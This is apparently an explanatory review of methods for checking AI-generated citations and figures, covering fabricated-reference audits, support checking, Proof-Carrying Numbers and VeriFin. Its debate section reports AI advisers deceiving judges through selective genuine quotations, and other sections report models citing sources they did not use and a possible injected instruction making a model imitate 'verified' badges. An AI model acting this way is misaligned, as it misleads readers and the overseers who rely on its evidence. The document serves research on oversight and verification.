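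OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since released newer models, but tests of them are scarce. In a pilot from October 2026, Ali and Elawady planted 10 non-existent references and 10 with corrupted details among 80 others from student dissertations. Claude Sonnet 5 flagged all 10 non-existent references. Gemini 3.5 Flash flagged 9, missing one whose title closely resembled a real paper's. Both models caught the corrupted details only some of the time. The results are encouraging, but ten cases are very few. Ali and Elawady also give no count of false alarms, so it is impossible to tell whether the newer models still have GPT-5.2's problem with genuine references.

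### Why genuine works look fabricated

Theses, technical reports and articles in small or non-English journals are often missing from the main catalogues, so a search for them fails just as a search for an invented work does. A lookup can also fail for technical reasons, such as Semantic Scholar's limit on how many requests a program may send. AtomGPT scores a reference zero if Semantic Scholar returns nothing, so a genuine work would also score zero if the lookup failed.

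Errors in extracting references can greatly distort an audit of citations. In January 2026, İlter reported that 17.0% of the citations in 50 survey papers on language models didn't correspond to real works. After a reader's question prompted a recheck, *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (İlter, November 2026) replaced that figure with 0.14%, or 13 fabricated references out of 9,012. The first version had extracted references from PDFs, and its rule for recognising DOIs often included the text that followed, which turned valid identifiers into broken ones. It had also extracted nothing from 16 of the 50 papers, which contained 9 of the 13 fabricated references.

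For the second version, İlter read the references from the files used to typeset the papers, and recorded a failed lookup as "not checked" instead of "not found". After two rounds of automatic searching, 138 references were still "not found". İlter checked them by hand, with help from an AI assistant, and classed only 7 as fabricated. Another 57 were web pages, reports, theses and similar items, 43 were works that the searches should have matched, and 13 were real works that the catalogues did not list. Most of the rest were real works with damaged entries.

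Other audits had similar results. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a study of papers on computing education, confirmed 30 of 464 suspicious references as fabricated. Sakai and colleagues confirmed a fabrication in only 5% of papers with a single flagged reference, but in 77% of those with four or more. A parsing error can easily affect one entry, but several unexplained failures in one list are less likely to be due to chance.

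### How common fabricated citations are

The two largest audits both cover about 2.5 million papers, but they measure different things. *Fabricated citations*, a May 2026 letter to *The Lancet*, covers biomedical papers published between January 2023 and February 2026. Topaz, Roguin and Gupta checked the 97.1 million of 125.6 million references (77%) that had an identifier from PubMed, the main catalogue of biomedical research. After comparing each reference with the record under its identifier, they used fixed rules and a language model to remove mismatches that looked like formatting problems. They then searched for the remaining titles in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar, and counted a reference as fabricated if its title appeared in none of them. If the title did appear, they recorded a wrong identifier.

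An audit identified 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. About one paper in 2,828 had at least one in 2023, rising to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. Three reviewers checked a sample of 500 entries and put the precision of the audit's detection system at 91%, but the study did not estimate how many fabrications the system had missed. Publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers, according to the University of Eastern Finland, which took part in the audit.

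Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, estimated how many references were fabricated without deciding which ones. They took 111 million references from arXiv, bioRxiv (biology preprints), SSRN (social science preprints), and a 10% sample of recent papers in PubMed Central, the biomedical archive that Topaz and colleagues also used. A title search in Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex matched 95.1% of the references. Removing non-academic sources and repairing badly parsed titles cut the unmatched share to 1.54%, and a search of Google Scholar reduced it further. The Google Scholar search also accepted a title if several other papers had cited it, so it could accept an invented work once enough authors had copied it.

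Some references had always failed to match, for the same ordinary reasons that cause errors in other checkers. The unmatched share was fairly stable until ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, so the researchers used that level as a baseline and attributed the later excess to language models. By August 2025, the excess was 0.39% of references on arXiv, 0.21% on bioRxiv, 1.91% on SSRN and 0.27% in PubMed Central. Assuming these trends lasted until December, they estimated 146,932 fabricated citations for 2025.

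The audits still differ widely, even for the same archive. Papers in the PubMed Central sample had about 51 references each, so an excess of 0.27% comes to roughly 1,400 fabricated references per 10,000 papers. Topaz and colleagues found 51 per 10,000 in the last quarter of 2025.

Much of the gap probably comes from which references each audit checked. Topaz and colleagues could find only fabrications with a PubMed identifier, which invented references often lack. They also designed their filters to avoid false accusations, so their count is a minimum. Zhao, Wang and colleagues included references without identifiers, but their method counts anything that made titles harder to match after 2022 as an effect of language models. They do have evidence that models are a major cause, because on arXiv the excess was higher in fields whose abstracts showed more signs of AI writing, with a correlation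 of 0.44. Neither audit can prove that a model invented any particular reference, but both found a sharp rise from mid-2024, and that shared finding is more reliable than either total.

Studies of computer science conferences also found an increase. Sakai and colleagues extracted 741,656 citations from 17,842 papers at three language technology conferences (ACL, NAACL and EMNLP). They looked up the citations that mentioned arXiv or one of these conferences, then checked 4,104 unmatched ones by hand, stopping at the first confirmed fabrication in each paper. They found fabricated citations in 20 papers from 2024 and 275 from 2025. The true numbers are probably higher because they looked up only some of the citations.

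*Phantom References* (Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem, 2026) used RefChecker to audit four conferences on machine learning and computer security. One scan cost about $0.04 per paper. The audit counted only works that do not exist and references with substantially wrong author lists. About one in twenty NeurIPS papers from 2025 had at least two likely cases. GPTZero reported finding hundreds of fabricated citations but listed only 100 that it had confirmed. Those came from about 1% of that year's papers, so 1% is a minimum. The one-in-twenty figure may be inflated, since RefChecker flagged half of the genuine references in Badalova and Mayr's test. However, some of those flags may have been for lesser errors that the audit did not count.

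## Checking that a cited source supports the claim

After confirming in a catalogue that an article exists, a checker still has to compare the claim with the article's text. It can match a quotation word for word, run an entailment model, or prompt a general language model to judge whether the text supports the claim.

### Three ways to compare a claim with its source

Exact matching works only on quotations. It searches the full text of the source for the quotation and returns "match" or "no match". This takes little computation and catches invented quotations, but it ignores meaning. Suppose an economist wrote, "We found no evidence that lower interest rates raised household spending." An explanation could quote just the last six words and pass the check. A genuine quotation can also fail because the writer silently corrected a typo.

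An entailment model is a language model trained to classify whether one text follows from another. Given a source passage and a claim, it outputs three probabilities: that the passage entails the claim, that it contradicts the claim, and that it does neither ("neutral").

Lakshmi Narayanan and colleagues compared an entailment model with three small language models on 2,035 scientific and clinical claims. Each model received the same five sentences from the source. The entailment model read them one at a time, so the researchers had to combine five sets of probabilities. They added up the entailment probabilities, giving more weight to more relevant sentences, did the same for contradiction, and calculated

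support score = entailment ÷ (entailment + contradiction)

A claim with a score of at least 0.52 counted as supported. The formula leaves out the neutral probabilities so that four irrelevant sentences cannot outweigh a relevant one, but this makes the score unreliable when all five are irrelevant. For one clinical claim, 97% of the weighted probability was neutral, but the remaining 3% gave a score of 0.551, so the system labelled the claim "supported" when the right answer was "not enough evidence". The system gave a definite verdict on 978 of the 1,025 claims that lacked enough evidence. The formula accounts for much of this error, because on claims from a dataset where every claim had a definite answer, the entailment model was right 74% of the time, about as often as the language models.

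A language model used as a judge takes instructions, the claim and the source passages as input and writes a verdict. It can read all the passages together, which helps when the evidence is spread over several sentences. Lakshmi Narayanan and colleagues instructed the models to use only the supplied sentences and to watch for numbers, units and qualifiers. Qwen3 did best, with an average F1 of 0.79 across the three verdicts, compared with 0.72 for Llama 3.1, 0.64 for Mistral and 0.32 for the entailment model.

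The judges made different mistakes. Qwen3 answered "not enough evidence" for 34% of the supported claims. Mistral labeled as supported 57 of the 152 claims that the source contradicted. For one contradicted claim, Llama 3.1 and Mistral both answered "not enough evidence", while Qwen3 and the entailment model correctly labeled it contradicted. These judges are far smaller than the leading models, so the results are a better guide to the kinds of error than to current error rates.

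The researchers also tried accepting a verdict only when the entailment model and the language model agreed, and otherwise answering "not enough evidence". With Qwen3, this corrected 11 wrong verdicts but overrode 133 right ones. The two models agreed on only 31% of the claims, but when they agreed, they were right 91% of the time.

### Citation recall and citation precision

Two measures describe how well the citations in a whole answer support it. Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, define them as follows:

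citation recall = statements that their citations fully support ÷ all statements that need support

citation precision = citations that support their statement ÷ all citations

"Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines" treats each sentence as one statement and requires support for every statement about the outside world, even an obvious one. It uses Rashkin and colleagues' test, under which a source supports a statement if it would be accurate to say "According to the source" and then the statement. Citation precision is the share of citations that support their statements. A citation that supports only part of a statement counts towards precision if the statement's citations together support all of it and no single citation does so alone.

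Suppose an answer about the Philippines has four statements and cites five sources, A to E.

| Statement | What the sources contain | Fully supported? | Citations that count |
|---|---|---|---|
| The economy grew 5.7% in 2024 (A). | A gives the figure. | Yes | 1 of 1 |
| Inflation and unemployment both fell (B, C). | B covers inflation and C covers unemployment. | Yes | 2 of 2 |
| Lower interest rates raised household spending (D, E). | D mentions only the lower rates. E is about another country. | No | 0 of 2 |
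| This spending was the main cause of growth. | The answer cites nothing. | No | None |

Citation recall is 2 ÷ 4 = 50%, and citation precision is 3 ÷ 5 = 60%. An answer needs both to be high. A system could raise its recall by attaching dozens of sources to every sentence, but its precision would drop sharply. An answer with one good citation and ten unsupported sentences would have 100% precision but low recall.

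### What audits of AI answers have found

In early 2023, Liu, Zhang and Liang put 1,450 queries to four search engines that answered in prose: Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat. Human annotators compared the answers with the cited pages. Average recall was 51.5% and average precision was 74.5%. YouChat's recall was only 11.1%, while the other three averaged 65%.

Bing Chat had the highest precision, at 89.5%, but annotators rated its answers the least helpful. It often copied sentences from its sources even when they did not address the question. When asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, it copied statements about biological evolution that its citations supported but that did not help the person asking.

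*An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025, *Nature Communications*) describes a larger, automated audit in medicine. The researchers used a tool called SourceCheckup to test seven models on 800 medical questions, which produced about 58,000 pairs of statements and sources. Depending on the model, the cited sources did not fully support 50% to 90% of the answers. Even for GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of the statements were unsupported, and nearly half the answers were not fully supported.

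Stanford HAI's *Generating Medical Errors* (2024) describes an earlier version, which covered five models. A language model writes questions based on medical reference sites and a Reddit forum, splits each answer into statements and judges whether the sources support them. A statement passes if any source in the answer supports it, which is more lenient than citation recall. In one failure, GPT-4 with web search wrote that the official criteria for gambling addiction apply equally to all groups, and cited a study that had concluded the opposite. In another, it recommended a starting dose for one type of defibrillator and cited a source that covered only a different type.

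Unsupported statements seem to cluster in certain answers. Just over half of the answers were fully supported. If 30% of statements lacked support at random, only 34% of three-statement answers would be fully supported (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7), and fewer of the longer ones. The type of question probably explains some of the clustering. In the earlier version, only 30% of the answers to questions based on the Reddit forum were fully supported. Those questions often need information from several medical fields and may have no clear answer.

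*SoK* reports hallucination rates of up to 33% for legal research tools. These rates are not directly comparable, because a hallucination can be either a false answer or a citation that fails to support a true answer.

Rao and colleagues cite two benchmarks of deep research systems, with mixed results. On the first, a 2025 benchmark of 100 doctoral-level research tasks, citation accuracy ranged from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search. That measure resembles precision, so leaving statements uncited does not lower a system's score. The second, DRACO, is a 2026 benchmark of 100 tasks based on real use of Perplexity. The best system scored 65% for citation quality and 68% for factual accuracy. The two benchmarks score citations differently, so DRACO's lower citation score does not mean that systems got worse. Both benchmarks predate the current leading models.

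*When fluency outpaces provenance*, a paper on AI health misinformation, distinguishes between whether a source supports a claim and whether it is adequate for the reader's purpose. For example, a study of healthy young adults might fully support a statement about a drug but still be a poor guide for an elderly patient.

### How well automatic judges agree with people

Human annotators do not always agree on what counts as support. Liu, Zhang and Liang had three people assess each of 250 answers, and pairs of annotators agreed at least 82% of the time on every kind of judgement. It would be unreasonable to expect a program to agree with a person much more often than people agree with each other.

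For SourceCheckup, Stanford HAI reports that GPT-4 agreed with the physicians' consensus more often than the physicians agreed with one another. This is encouraging, but the comparison favours the model because a consensus evens out individual mistakes. A physician would probably also agree with the consensus more often than with a single colleague.

In *Evaluating Evidence Attribution in Generated Fact Checking Explanations*, Xing, Baldwin and Lau (2025) instead had language models write explanations for 100 fact-checks, citing numbered pieces of evidence. They then hid the citations to one piece of evidence and asked annotators to find every sentence that should cite it. If the original citations were accurate, the annotators should put them back in the same places. For the best explanations, by GPT-4, the average F1 was about 0.74, with wide variation between explanations. Some of the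 mismatches may be the annotators' mistakes, since they agreed with each other only moderately well.

When Xing and colleagues gave the same task to software, language models matched the human annotators better than entailment models did. A likely reason is that a language model can read the whole explanation, while automated evaluations usually give an entailment model only the sentence being checked. For example, one sentence in an explanation of a hoax about Facebook donations begins "This increased visibility", which means little by itself.

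### Quotation checks in AI debates

Researchers have used exact matching in experiments on debate, a proposed method of AI oversight. In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question, and a judge who knows less than they do chooses between them. Each side has an incentive to expose the other's false claims, so researchers hope people could use debate to supervise systems more knowledgeable than themselves.

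Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) first tested this with human debaters in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. The questions were about science-fiction stories that the debaters had read but the judge had not. A debater could write up to 750 characters per turn, of which up to 250 could be quotations. The software highlighted text that appeared word for word in the story, so the judge knew that the quotations were genuine but could not see the surrounding text or anything else the debaters had left out. On average, a debate revealed 3.5% of the story.

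For comparison, judges also questioned a single adviser, who had a 50% chance of being assigned the wrong answer. Judges were right in 84% of the debates and 74% of these consultations, even though advisers revealed more of the story (5.8%) than debaters did. Advisers who argued for the wrong answer deceived the judge 40% of the time. Michael and colleagues examined the roughly 25 consultations that judges got wrong and found that in 52% of them, the judge had failed to get the key evidence from a dishonest adviser.

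In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) replaced the debaters with language models. A program marked each quotation "verified" if it matched the story and "unverified" if it did not, and the researchers told the judges to trust only the verified ones. "Verified" meant only that the words were in the story. Human judges were right 88% of the time with a debate, 78% with one adviser and 60% with no help.

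In a separate test with GPT-4 Turbo as both debater and judge, accuracy fell when the debaters could not quote, because the side with the wrong answer could lie more easily. Accuracy was highest when the debaters could only quote and not argue. Matching quotations against the source therefore made lying harder, but language-model judges sometimes still believed quotations marked "unverified".

Genuine quotations could also mislead. Khan and colleagues found that advisers with the wrong answer often picked lines that seemed to support it and avoided lines that would disprove it. The judge could ask for contrary evidence, but if the adviser gave none, the judge could not tell whether none existed or the adviser was hiding it. Failure to extract the key evidence played a part in 74% of the consultations that human judges got wrong. In a debate, the opponent can quote the missing line if they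 find it. Poor use of evidence by the side with the right answer contributed to 67% of the debates that judges got wrong.

Ordinary explanations can also mislead by quoting a source accurately but leaving out context. An article might say that household spending rose in 2024 and, two pages later, that public investment contributed more to growth. An explanation that quoted only the first passage would pass any test of whether the quotation appears in the source, but it would give a false impression of what caused the growth.

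Later work has questioned how widely the debate results apply. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) points out that the early experiments artificially limited the judge to short verified quotations. It also describes later experiments in which debate was not significantly better than simply asking the weaker model when the debaters had no hidden information. Some of the benefit may therefore come from letting the judge see parts of a hidden text. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) relays a similar concern that an experiment cannot fully test the advantages theory predicts for debate when debaters have both verified quotations and privileged access to the text.

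Selection is also a problem in theory. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) argues that a debate can produce a correct verdict from accurate reports while the debaters still choose what else the judge learns. This information could influence how the judge interprets the evidence or decides later questions.

Someone reading an AI explanation with matched quotations is in much the same position as a judge with a single adviser. A checker can do better because it often has the whole source and can search it for passages that conflict with the claim. It loses some of this advantage if it reads only the few sentences closest to the claim.

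### Whether the model used the source it cites

A source can support a claim even if the model never used it to write the claim. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call a citation correct if the source supports the statement, and faithful if the source also influenced what the model wrote. Suppose someone asks for the capital of Germany and the model retrieves a document naming Berlin. The model might take the answer from the document and cite it, or it might have learned the answer in training and then look for a document that agrees to cite. The reader sees the same text in both cases. Wallat and colleagues call the second process post-rationalisation.

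Some systems are designed to write the whole answer first and then search separately for sources to attach to it. Others write the answer and its citations together from retrieved documents, so their citations may be faithful but aren't guaranteed to be.

Wallat and colleagues tested a model of the latter kind, Cohere's Command R+. They took a short phrase from its answer, usually two to four words, added it to a document that did not really support the statement, and asked the question again. When the statement reappeared, the model cited the altered document 57% of the time if it was a relevant document the model had not cited before, and 12% of the time if it was a random one.

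The third version of the test used documents that the model had already cited for another statement, and the rate was 55%. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, show that such raw rates can mislead because the model may cite a document again for the original reason, whether or not anyone has added a phrase. In their experiment, the raw rate was 79% to 90%, but the model had already cited every one of these documents before the researchers added anything.

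Khan and Bhuyan altered previously uncited documents and found a smaller effect than Wallat and colleagues had. They added four words from an answer by Qwen2.5-7B to a retrieved passage that the answer had not cited. About one citation in seven moved to the altered passage on two sets of questions based on Wikipedia, compared with 9% on a third set and 3% on questions based on web pages. In one case, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker and cited an article about him. After the researchers added four words to a plot summary of a Batman television episode, the model gave the same answer but cited the summary.

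The difference from the 57% rate may come from the models or from the scoring, because Wallat and colleagues counted only answers in which the statement reappeared. Khan and Bhuyan also tested three versions of Qwen that other researchers had trained further by rewarding correct answers. These versions' citations were no more faithful, although the experiment could easily have missed a change of a few percentage points.

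These experiments show that matching words can lead a model to cite a passage, but not where its answer came from. The model may have learned Ledger's role from the article and then cited the wrong passage. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) tested the origin of answers more directly. They took a fact, such as a date, that appeared in both the answer and the retrieved passages, replaced it with a false value throughout the passages and asked the question again. The model had used the passages if it gave the false value, and had relied on memory if it repeated the original.

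The smallest of six models answered from memory 1.2% of the time, and Llama 3.1 8B did so 15.7% of the time. The four largest models gave a citation with 89% to 100% of their answers from memory, about the same share as for answers from the passages. How often a model answers from memory depends on how believable the false value is. One Qwen model did so 4.6% of the time when the false date was two to five years off, and 16.3% when it was more than a century off. A model that rejects an absurd date might well have used the passage if the date had been right, so 4.6% is probably closer to normal behaviour.

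Abbas and colleagues also found that an entailment model could not distinguish answers from memory from the others. They attribute this to models citing passages that agree with their answers. But in this experiment, the altered passages no longer contained the original value, so the entailment model should have detected the conflict. For one Qwen model, none of the 35 passages cited for answers from memory contained the value in the answer, yet the entailment model rated those answers as better supported than the rest. A simple search for the date would have caught the changed value that the entailment model missed. In ordinary use, the source usually agrees with the model's memory, and then no check of support can reveal that the model didn't use the source.

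van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked for the cause inside Llama 3.1 8B. They asked it questions such as "What is the capital of Uganda?", once with a relevant document and once with an irrelevant one. They then copied parts of the model's internal activity from one run into the other to see which parts changed its decision to cite. Much depended on whether a name in the question, such as Uganda, also appeared in the document. The model's internal representation of the answer itself, Kampala, was not among the strongest influences.

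When van Dort and Heuss amplified the parts of the model that encouraged citation, they restored more than 90% of the missing citations with almost no effect on the answers. They conclude that the process that determines whether a model cites a source can run alongside the one that writes the answer. They studied one small model answering simple questions, so larger models may work differently.

Detecting post-rationalisation without altering the sources is difficult. Abbas and colleagues compared ten methods, and the best group measured how much the retrieved passages changed the model's probability for the disputed word. These methods scored 0.79 on average, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. That is too weak for practical use when most answers do come from the passages, because false alarms would be common. The change in probability also reflects whether the model could have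 produced the answer without the passages, and a model that could have done so may still have taken the answer from them.

Post-rationalisation matters less for a simple figure than for an explanation. If a model takes a 5.7% growth rate for the Philippine economy from its training data and then cites an official database that gives the same number, the reader can still confirm the figure. But economists may disagree about the main cause of that growth. If the model generates an explanation first and then searches for sources that agree with it, every citation may support its statement while the answer leaves out the evidence against it.

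## Checking numbers against databases

A database is easier to check against than an article because each figure has its own record, with fields such as country, year and unit. A program can compare the number in a sentence with the stored number without interpreting any prose. The harder problem is making sure it has the right record.

### How Proof-Carrying Numbers works

A model can retrieve the right figure and still write a different one. Solatorio designed Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN) at the World Bank in 2025 to catch this error in chatbots that answer from official statistics. The model writes the text, but a separate display program determines which numbers get a verified tag.

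Suppose someone asks how fast the Philippine economy grew in 2024. The system first retrieves a record with seven fields:

- Identifier: 0328
- Indicator: annual GDP growth
- Entity: the Philippines
- Time: 2024
- Value: 5.69201612823412
- Unit: per cent
- Metadata: for example, the version of the dataset

The developer instructs the model to wrap each number it takes from a record in code that carries the record's identifier. The display program uses the identifier to look up the record and compares the model's number with the one in the record. If they match under a permitted rule, the reader sees a verified tag and can look up the source. If they don't match, the reader sees a warning. Numbers without this code stay unmarked.

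Solatorio defines four matching rules. In the formulas, v is the number in the text, converted to the record's unit, and v* is the stored value.

- Exact: v = v*
- Rounded: round(v) = round(v*), with both numbers rounded to the same number of decimal places
- Alias: v × s = v*, where s is a permitted scale, such as 1,000 for "thousand"
- Tolerance: v* − m ≤ v ≤ v* + m, and the text includes a qualifier such as "about". The margin m is either a fixed amount δ or a share of the stored value, ρ × |v*|, whichever is larger.

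The verdict on the Philippine figure depends on the rule:

| Number in the text | Exact | Rounded to one decimal | Rounded to a whole number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.69% | Flagged | Accepted | Accepted |
| 5.7% | Flagged | Accepted | Accepted |
| 5.74% | Flagged | Accepted | Accepted |
| 6% | Flagged | Flagged | Accepted |

In Solatorio's demonstration, the model wrote 5.69%, and the display program flagged it because the program used exact matching, though few readers would call the figure wrong. The rounding rule accepts 5.69%, but it also accepts 5.74%, because it rounds both numbers before comparing them. A stricter rule would round only the stored value, to as many decimals as the text shows. It would accept 5.69%, 5.7% and 6% but flag 5.74%.

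The alias rule can reject a correctly rounded number. One of Solatorio's examples gives Philippine GDP in 2020 as $361,751,145,451.597. If a model writes "$361.8 billion", the alias rule alone rejects it because the scaled number is about $49 million too high. The tolerance rule with a margin of 0.1% would accept the figure only if the model wrote "about $361.8 billion".

A policy lists the rules that an application permits. Solatorio suggests that data providers publish a policy with their figures, such as exact matching for drug doses and one decimal place for economic growth. Adding a rule to a policy can never make a passing number fail, but replacing a rule can, even if the new one seems more lenient. For example, a stored value of 5.49 and a value of 5.5 in the text match to one decimal place but not to the nearest whole number, where they round to 5 and 6.

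### What the theorems guarantee

Solatorio's soundness theorem states that if a number has a verified tag, at least one retrieved record matches it under the policy. The proof is short because the program adds the tag only after finding a match. The fail-closed theorem states that a number stays unverified if it has no identifier, if no record has that identifier, or if the comparison fails. A model error can therefore leave a correct number untagged, but it cannot put a tag on a number that matches no record.

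A model might also write "verified" or a tick after a number, perhaps because a web page it had read contained instructions to do so. The display program ignores such text and works out each number's status from the comparison alone, but a reader might still be fooled. Solatorio's sample code removes imitation badges only from inside bound numbers, so a tick typed elsewhere in the answer could still appear. The real tag therefore needs to look different from anything the model can type.

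A more serious gap in the soundness theorem is that all four rules compare only values, and none checks the indicator, entity or time against the sentence. If the model writes "Vietnam's economy grew 5.7% in 2024" and binds the number to record 0328, it gets a verified tag under one-decimal rounding. With the same binding, a sentence that gave 5.7% as Philippine growth in 2023, or as the inflation rate, would also pass, and so would "The economy shrank by 5.7%". A correct statement that an economy shrank by 3% could fail, because the database stores the change as −3.

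In a mild case from Solatorio's demonstration, the model wrote that growth in 2024 "is projected to be" 5.69%, although the year was over and the database held an official figure. With a rounding rule, the number would have passed, and the reader would have seen a verified tag in a sentence that wrongly called the figure a projection.

Readers can catch some of these errors if the tag displays the record's details when they point at it. A developer could also have a language model compare the sentence with the record's fields, but that model would make mistakes too.

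### How often the number comes from the wrong record

*Towards Verifiable Text Generation with Symbolic References* (Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues, 2023) introduced SymGen, in which the model writes the name of a data field, such as the visiting team's score, instead of the number, and a program fills in the value. This prevents copying errors, but the model can still choose the wrong field or write a number as ordinary text.

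In 20 summaries of basketball games, more than 99.5% of the references pointed to the right field. When the researchers instead added references afterwards, by searching the data for values that appeared in the text, only 35% to 46% were right, presumably because many fields in basketball statistics hold the same number. This is a good reason to have the model link each number to its field as it writes.

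Company accounts pose a similar problem. Tesseract Academy's *Provenance beats plausibility, but only if you scope it* (2026) tested simple checks on answers to FinanceBench, a set of questions about company filings. A typical filing contained 1,270 different numbers. Checking whether the answer's figure appeared anywhere in the filing caught only 3.6% of the wrong answers, because a wrong figure usually matched some number in it.

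Torroba Hennigen and colleagues also tested whether readers notice when a number comes from the wrong field. They planted errors by changing a reference to point to another field whose value was within two units of the original. Sixty people then checked summaries, some of which let them point at a number to see where it came from. With this help they were about 20% faster and felt more confident, but they were no better at finding errors. Each person checked only four summaries, so the study could have missed a small improvement. Even so, PCN should not depend on readers to catch these errors.

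SymGen had an easy task in one respect, since the model received the data for a single game. Google's DataGemma models had to query Data Commons, a collection of more than 250 billion public data points. *Knowing When to Ask* (Radhakrishnan, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes one design in which the model writes a statistic and a plain-language question about it. A program turns the question into a database query, and the reader sees the model's number next to the one from Data Commons.

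The number from Data Commons was correct in about 58% of cases. The smaller model's own number was correct in 5% of cases and the larger model's in 17%. Both Data Commons and the model were wrong in 27% to 33% of cases, mostly because Data Commons had returned a related statistic instead of the one in question. It often did this when it lacked the right one.

These results show that it is risky to treat every mismatch as an error by the model. The published percentages imply that the two models together wrote about 37 correct numbers. For about 18 of those, evaluators did not mark the number from Data Commons as correct. A checker that treated the database as correct would probably have wrongly flagged about half of the correct numbers.

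Data Commons returned nothing for more than three quarters of the questions. The main reason was missing data, which a better language model would not fix. Data Commons has much thinner coverage outside the United States.

In DataGemma's other design, the system retrieves tables first and a language model writes the answer from them. About 99% of the numbers in these answers were accurate, but the evaluators compared them only with the retrieved tables, so this figure measures how accurately the model copied the numbers. The model's conclusions from those numbers were right 72% to 76% of the time. It used statistics from the tables in only 24% to 29% of its answers.

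Google has since given AI agents a standard connection for querying Data Commons. Shah (2025) announced it in *Introducing the Data Commons Model Context Protocol (MCP) Server*. Developers first had to run the connecting software themselves. Google now hosts it (Moscoe, 2026, *Access public data insights faster*), which makes access easier but does not ensure that an agent requests the right statistic.

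A recent test suggests choosing the right data is still difficult. In *Can Coding Agents Reproduce Official Statistics?*, Necula (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 5 thirty questions about data from Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office. Each question named the dataset, and the model had to write a program to fetch the figures and do any calculations. Necula ran every question three times, for 90 runs under each set of conditions.

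When the model had only the question and the dataset's name, it selected the wrong data within the dataset in 39 runs. This can happen because a dataset may hold both real and nominal GDP, for example, or cover several age groups. A short description of the dataset's codes cut these errors to 4 runs, but other mistakes remained, such as giving the wrong unit. With the description and up to three attempts, the model got 77% of its answers entirely correct. Of the answers from programs that ran successfully, 21% to 23% were still wrong, and the user got no warning.

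Necula did not test PCN, but PCN will mark a number as verified if the model copies it accurately from the wrong record. The Eurostat results suggest that developers can prevent many of these errors by giving the model clear descriptions of the data.

The experiment also showed that a strict check can easily reject correct answers. In an earlier run, the instructions did not specify how to write units or label rankings, and correct answers failed because they used a code such as "PC_GDP" instead of "percent of GDP". Measured accuracy was 23 points lower than in the later run.

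Solatorio gives no comparable figures for PCN. The paper says early experiments got models to bind numbers with "reasonable recall", but it reports no rate and no user study. The rate matters because a correct number that the model fails to bind looks the same as a guess. The World Bank's *Strengthening governance and trust in AI-based data dissemination with Proof-Carrying Numbers* acknowledges that models may not follow the instruction to use the PCN format.

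The World Bank nevertheless uses PCN in Data360 Chat, a chatbot for its development statistics. In *The problem PCN addresses*, the Bank also recommends PCN for finance, medicine, law and education. Neither that page nor Solatorio's published code includes measured error rates.

The World Bank's documentation for the chatbot, *Data AI Chatbot*, says the tags let people "See which numbers you can trust". Solatorio's paper is more cautious, warning that users may mistake a tag for a guarantee that the whole statement is correct. The documentation also says "unverified" means that the model answered without data from a tool. But a number can also be unverified because the model copied it correctly from the database and failed to bind it.

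### Fixing the formula before checking the answer

PCN covers only numbers that a record contains, so it cannot yet verify a total, ratio or average the model has calculated. SymGen allows calculations, such as adding the scores from two quarters to get the half-time score. But the model writes the formula, and a wrong formula can produce a wrong number even if every reference in it is right.

A checker could instead accept any answer that some simple calculation on the source's figures would produce. Tesseract Academy tried this on 638 FinanceBench answers whose figures did not appear in the cited evidence. The test accepted 629 of them, and 45.8% of those were wrong. A page with dozens of numbers allows so many calculations that one of them will match almost any answer.

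VeriFin avoids this by settling on the formula without looking at the answer. Hall, Shome and Eiers (2026), in *VeriFin*, designed it for questions about company accounts. American companies file their accounts in a format called XBRL, which labels each figure with its meaning, period and unit. Companies also use it to declare which items add up to which totals. VeriFin works in four steps:

1. A language model reads the question and the evidence from the filing, and proposes which figures, period, unit and formula to use.
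2. A program finds each figure in the XBRL data and uses the filed value, whatever number the language model may have read.
3. The program looks for a source for the formula: the question itself, the company's declared totals, a list of standard financial measures, or a definition in the filing.
4. A solver called Z3, a program that tests whether a set of mathematical conditions can all hold at once, checks the answer.

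If the program cannot find a figure or a clear source for the formula, VeriFin abstains. Otherwise, the solver accepts the answer if

|f(x₁, …, xₙ) − a| ≤ τ

where f is the formula, the x values are the filed figures and a is the answer. The tolerance τ is half a unit in the last place that the filing reports.

Hall and colleagues use the example of Apple's total operating expenses in its 2025 financial year. The company reported $34,550 million for research and development and $27,601 million for selling, general and administrative costs. The declared formula adds the two:

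34,550 + 27,601 = 62,151 million dollars

Apple reports to the nearest million, so τ is $0.5 million. An answer of $62,151 million passes, but $62,152 million fails because it is off by $1 million. The 2024 total, $57,467 million, also fails. If the system applies the formula literally, so does "$62.2 billion", although it is correctly rounded.

The declared formula also defines what counts as an operating expense. Someone who included the cost of goods sold would get $283,111 million without making any arithmetic error. Z3 is useful mainly for identifying which figures or conditions conflict when an answer fails, since the sum itself hardly needs a solver.

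### How well VeriFin performs

Hall and colleagues tested VeriFin on six language models' answers to financial questions. They wrote 600 questions for a new dataset, XBRLFiling, and took 67 from FinanceBench and 403 from TAT-DQA, which covers tables and text in financial reports. The table gives totals for all six models and for GPT-5.5, the most accurate of them. The counts of rejected wrong answers are calculated from the paper's other figures.

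| Dataset | Answers by | Correct, accepted | Correct, rejected | Wrong, accepted | Wrong, rejected | Abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XBRLFiling | All six models | 1,864 | 318 | 0 | 1,375 | 43 |
| XBRLFiling | GPT-5.5 | 560 | 37 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| FinanceBench | All six models | 138 | 51 | 0 | 89 | 122 |
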